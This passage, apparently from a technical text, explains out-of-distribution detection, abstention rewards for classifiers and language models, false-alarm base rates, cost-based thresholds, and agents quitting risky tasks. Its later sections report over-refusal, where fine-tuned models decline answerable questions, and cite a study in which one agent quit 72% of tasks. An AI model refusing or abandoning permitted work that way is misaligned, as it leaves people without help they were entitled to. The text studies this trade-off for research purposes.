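Li and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when the outliers resembled the ordinary classes. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra output. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

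The surname classifier would have the same problem. If a developer added a nineteenth output and trained it on English place names, the network would learn that "-ton" often indicates a place, and its confidence in real surnames with that ending would fall.

### A guarantee for very large inputs

An ordinary "none of these" output gives no guarantee far from the training data, because one of the other logits may grow faster. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solved this by computing the extra logit from the squares of the network's features:

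ordinary logit = w·g + b

extra logit = v·g² + c

Here g is the list of features in the last layer before the output, w and v are weights, and b and c are constants. All the weights in v must be positive. Suppose there is only one feature, the ordinary logit is 3g, and the extra logit is 0.1g² − 5. At g = 10 the logits are 30 and 5, so the ordinary class wins. At g = 100 they are 300 and 995, so the network outputs "none of these". The researchers proved that in a ReLU network, scaling up almost any input far enough makes the extra class win.

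They tested this with noise scaled up 10,000 times and an alarm that let 95% of ordinary images through. Their network accepted none of the scaled noise. Networks trained with outlier exposure accepted nearly all of it in most tests, and results for networks with an ordinary extra output varied widely between training runs.

On realistic outliers, the squared version did about as well as an ordinary extra output. For CIFAR-100, it accepted 25.9% of the outliers, compared with 27.5% for the ordinary version, 60.2% for outlier exposure and 77.2% for standard training. The guarantee therefore did little harm to performance, but it covers only inputs that produce very large features, so it would not help the surname classifier, whose features cannot grow large.

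### Making abstention the fallback

Image networks often revert toward the optimal constant solution on strange inputs, and Kang and colleagues used this tendency to make a classifier abstain. They trained a network to predict the reward for each option, which was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The system then chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always choosing a particular class is

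0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining has an average reward of 0, which is higher than the average for choosing any class, so a network that reverts to these averages abstains. On familiar images, choosing a class has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if that class has more than an 80% chance of being right.

On four image datasets, this system scored about the same as a standard classifier on ordinary images, and its lead grew as the images became stranger. It also abstained more often on stranger images, while the standard classifier almost never abstained. The comparison is somewhat biased in the system's favor, because abstaining was never a correct answer in the standard classifier's training. A fairer comparison would be with the same classifier plus a rule to abstain when its confidence is below 80%. The researchers tested such a rule only in an idealized form, as an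 upper limit, with a threshold based on calibration to the strange images themselves.

The method needs no examples of outliers, but it works only if the network reverts. It would probably not help with an airplane that shares a feature with cats, or with images that an attacker has altered to raise the network's confidence.

### Paying a language model to stop

Language models can learn from a similar reward. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and a value *c* between 0 and 1 for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know". To earn the most points on average, a model should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above *c*.

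Standard reinforcement learning often failed to produce this behavior. In one maze, a small network could try for the goal or retreat to an easily reached safe square. It stopped retreating when the reward for doing so was 0.1, and soon retreated every time when the reward was 0.3 or more. A model that almost always retreats gives training few successes to reinforce.

The researchers' alternative maximizes

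(1 − c) ln(probability of success) + c ln(1 − probability of error)

Because training uses the logarithm of the chance of success, doubling a tiny chance is worth as much as doubling a large one, so the model still gains from learning to solve the task. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the most cautious model gave wrong answers to 8.9% of problems, compared with 79.1% for a model trained only to succeed. Its success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower, so it gave about 23 fewer wrong answers for each right answer lost.

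The trade-off was this favorable partly because the original model was wrong so often. The cautious model must have given its fallback response to at least 73% of the problems. Every problem has a right answer, so these responses were loud failures, and a user who wanted solutions would have received few.

### Does abstention carry over to other questions?

A model that has learned to abstain on one kind of question may not abstain on another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through fine-tuning generalizes poorly across subjects and models, and that later fine-tuning can weaken it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 datasets and found that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention got worse even in maths and science, the subjects developers had trained the reasoning models on.

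The reward determines which kind of abstention a model learns. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about who held a position or was married to someone at a given time. "No Answer" earned a point if the question had no answer and nothing if it had one. Models were therefore rewarded for recognizing unanswerable questions, but not for abstaining when they didn't know an answer that existed. Reinforcement learning raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models recognized by 20% compared with imitating example answers alone. But the researchers also found signs of overconfidence after both kinds of training, and a trade-off between accuracy and abstention.

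*Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to abstain from unanswerable questions and explain what information was missing. The model matched or beat much larger models on these questions and largely kept its performance on answerable ones. The explanation lets the user supply the missing information and ask again.

*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training on a single unanswerable maths problem is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. Its tests included 424 questions on maths, history and graduate-level science, half of them answerable, so a model could not score well by always abstaining.

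Fine-tuning a model to abstain often causes over-refusal, where the model declines questions it could have answered. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that this fine-tuning can leave a model either too cautious or still prone to hallucination. Choosing training examples to match what the particular model knows, as in the relabeling experiment on trivia questions, reduces both risks.

### Why most alarms can be false

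Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the inputs it looks for are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and that a detector catches 95% of them while flagging 5% of the rest. It catches 95 of the 100 OOD inputs but also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only about one in six of its 590 alarms is real.

The next table varies the numbers but keeps the detector's catch rate at 95%.

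| Share of inputs that are OOD | Ordinary inputs flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 6 | 5% | 1,583 | 417 | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 95 | 941 | 9% |
| 1% | 38.5% | 95 | 3,812 | 2% |

The first row uses the mix from Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, one outlier for every five ordinary images. The last two rows use the false-alarm rates they measured for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after outlier exposure. A detector that looks reliable in such a test could therefore raise mostly false alarms in a service where outliers are rare. If outliers were 1% of inputs, the detector could flag no more than about 1% of ordinary inputs for half its alarms to be real.

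False alarms also make real ones less effective. Checking 590 alarms at two minutes each takes nearly 20 hours. If the staff have time for only a fifth of them, chosen at random, they will find about 19 of the 100 OOD inputs. A reviewer who has learned that five alarms in six are false has a reason to look less carefully at the next one. The system still fails loudly, but people are less likely to act on its warnings.

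### Setting the threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on how much each mistake costs. If a missed OOD input costs M and a false alarm costs F, flagging an input is worthwhile when its probability of being OOD is above

F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $2 of a reviewer's time and a miss costs $100, the threshold for raising an alarm is a probability of about 2%. Applying this threshold requires a calibrated probability, which few detectors provide.

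A developer can compare alarm thresholds by counting mistakes on a realistic mix of inputs. Suppose the original threshold catches 95 of 100 out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and raises about 495 false alarms on ordinary ones. A stricter threshold catches only 60 of the OOD inputs but flags just 0.5% of the ordinary ones, or about 50. It therefore misses 35 more OOD inputs and raises about 445 fewer false alarms. The original threshold is better only if a miss does more than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm, which may well be true for a medical scan but probably isn't for a photo-sorting app.

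### Handing over and quitting

After an alarm, the system can pass the decision to a person, take a safe default action or stop. Passing it on works best when the person has information the model lacked, as a clerk might after checking a membership form. The handoff also has to come early enough. In CoinRun, requests for help triggered by an agent's uncertainty mostly came after the agent had missed the coin.

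In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents would quit risky tasks if the prompt allowed it. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent with no option to quit assumed the first was correct and sent the money. With clear instructions on when to quit, an agent stopped and asked which address to use.

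Another language model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling it that it must quit in certain cases, such as when it could not rule out harm, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

The average loss in helpfulness was small, but it varied between models. Several open models became slightly more helpful, although most of them rarely quit. For the six commercial models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by 0.31. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks with almost no loss in helpfulness, probably because its usual attempts scored only 1.05 out of 3.

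All the tasks had vague instructions and serious risks, so quitting was often the right choice. The experiment did not measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon an ordinary task, such as booking a meeting room. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse response and suggest that agents should learn when to ask a question instead.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is not always safe. A car that brakes hard on a motorway whenever it detects an unfamiliar object could cause a crash. An agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave the records in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Arora and colleagues therefore include restoring the database to its earlier state among their possible fallbacks.

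In such cases there is a good argument for a default that keeps the system running, such as slowing gradually while staying in lane or holding a robot arm's voltage within a safe bound. If a warning would only distract the driver, the same argument supports a quiet default. Li and colleagues similarly note that users may want a classifier to handle altered inputs correctly, such as images from a different hospital, instead of flagging them.

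But a system can give a warning without stopping. The car can slow down, stay in its lane and alert the driver that it has not recognized something ahead. If the driver has no time to respond, the car can at least record the event, which makes the failure loud to an engineer, though not to the driver. An engineer can also use the log to find a stretch of road where the default takes effect far more often than elsewhere. The researcher with the membership list has an easier choice, because nothing dangerous happens if the classifier leaves a row unclassified. The program can leave doubtful rows out of the English total and report their number beside it.
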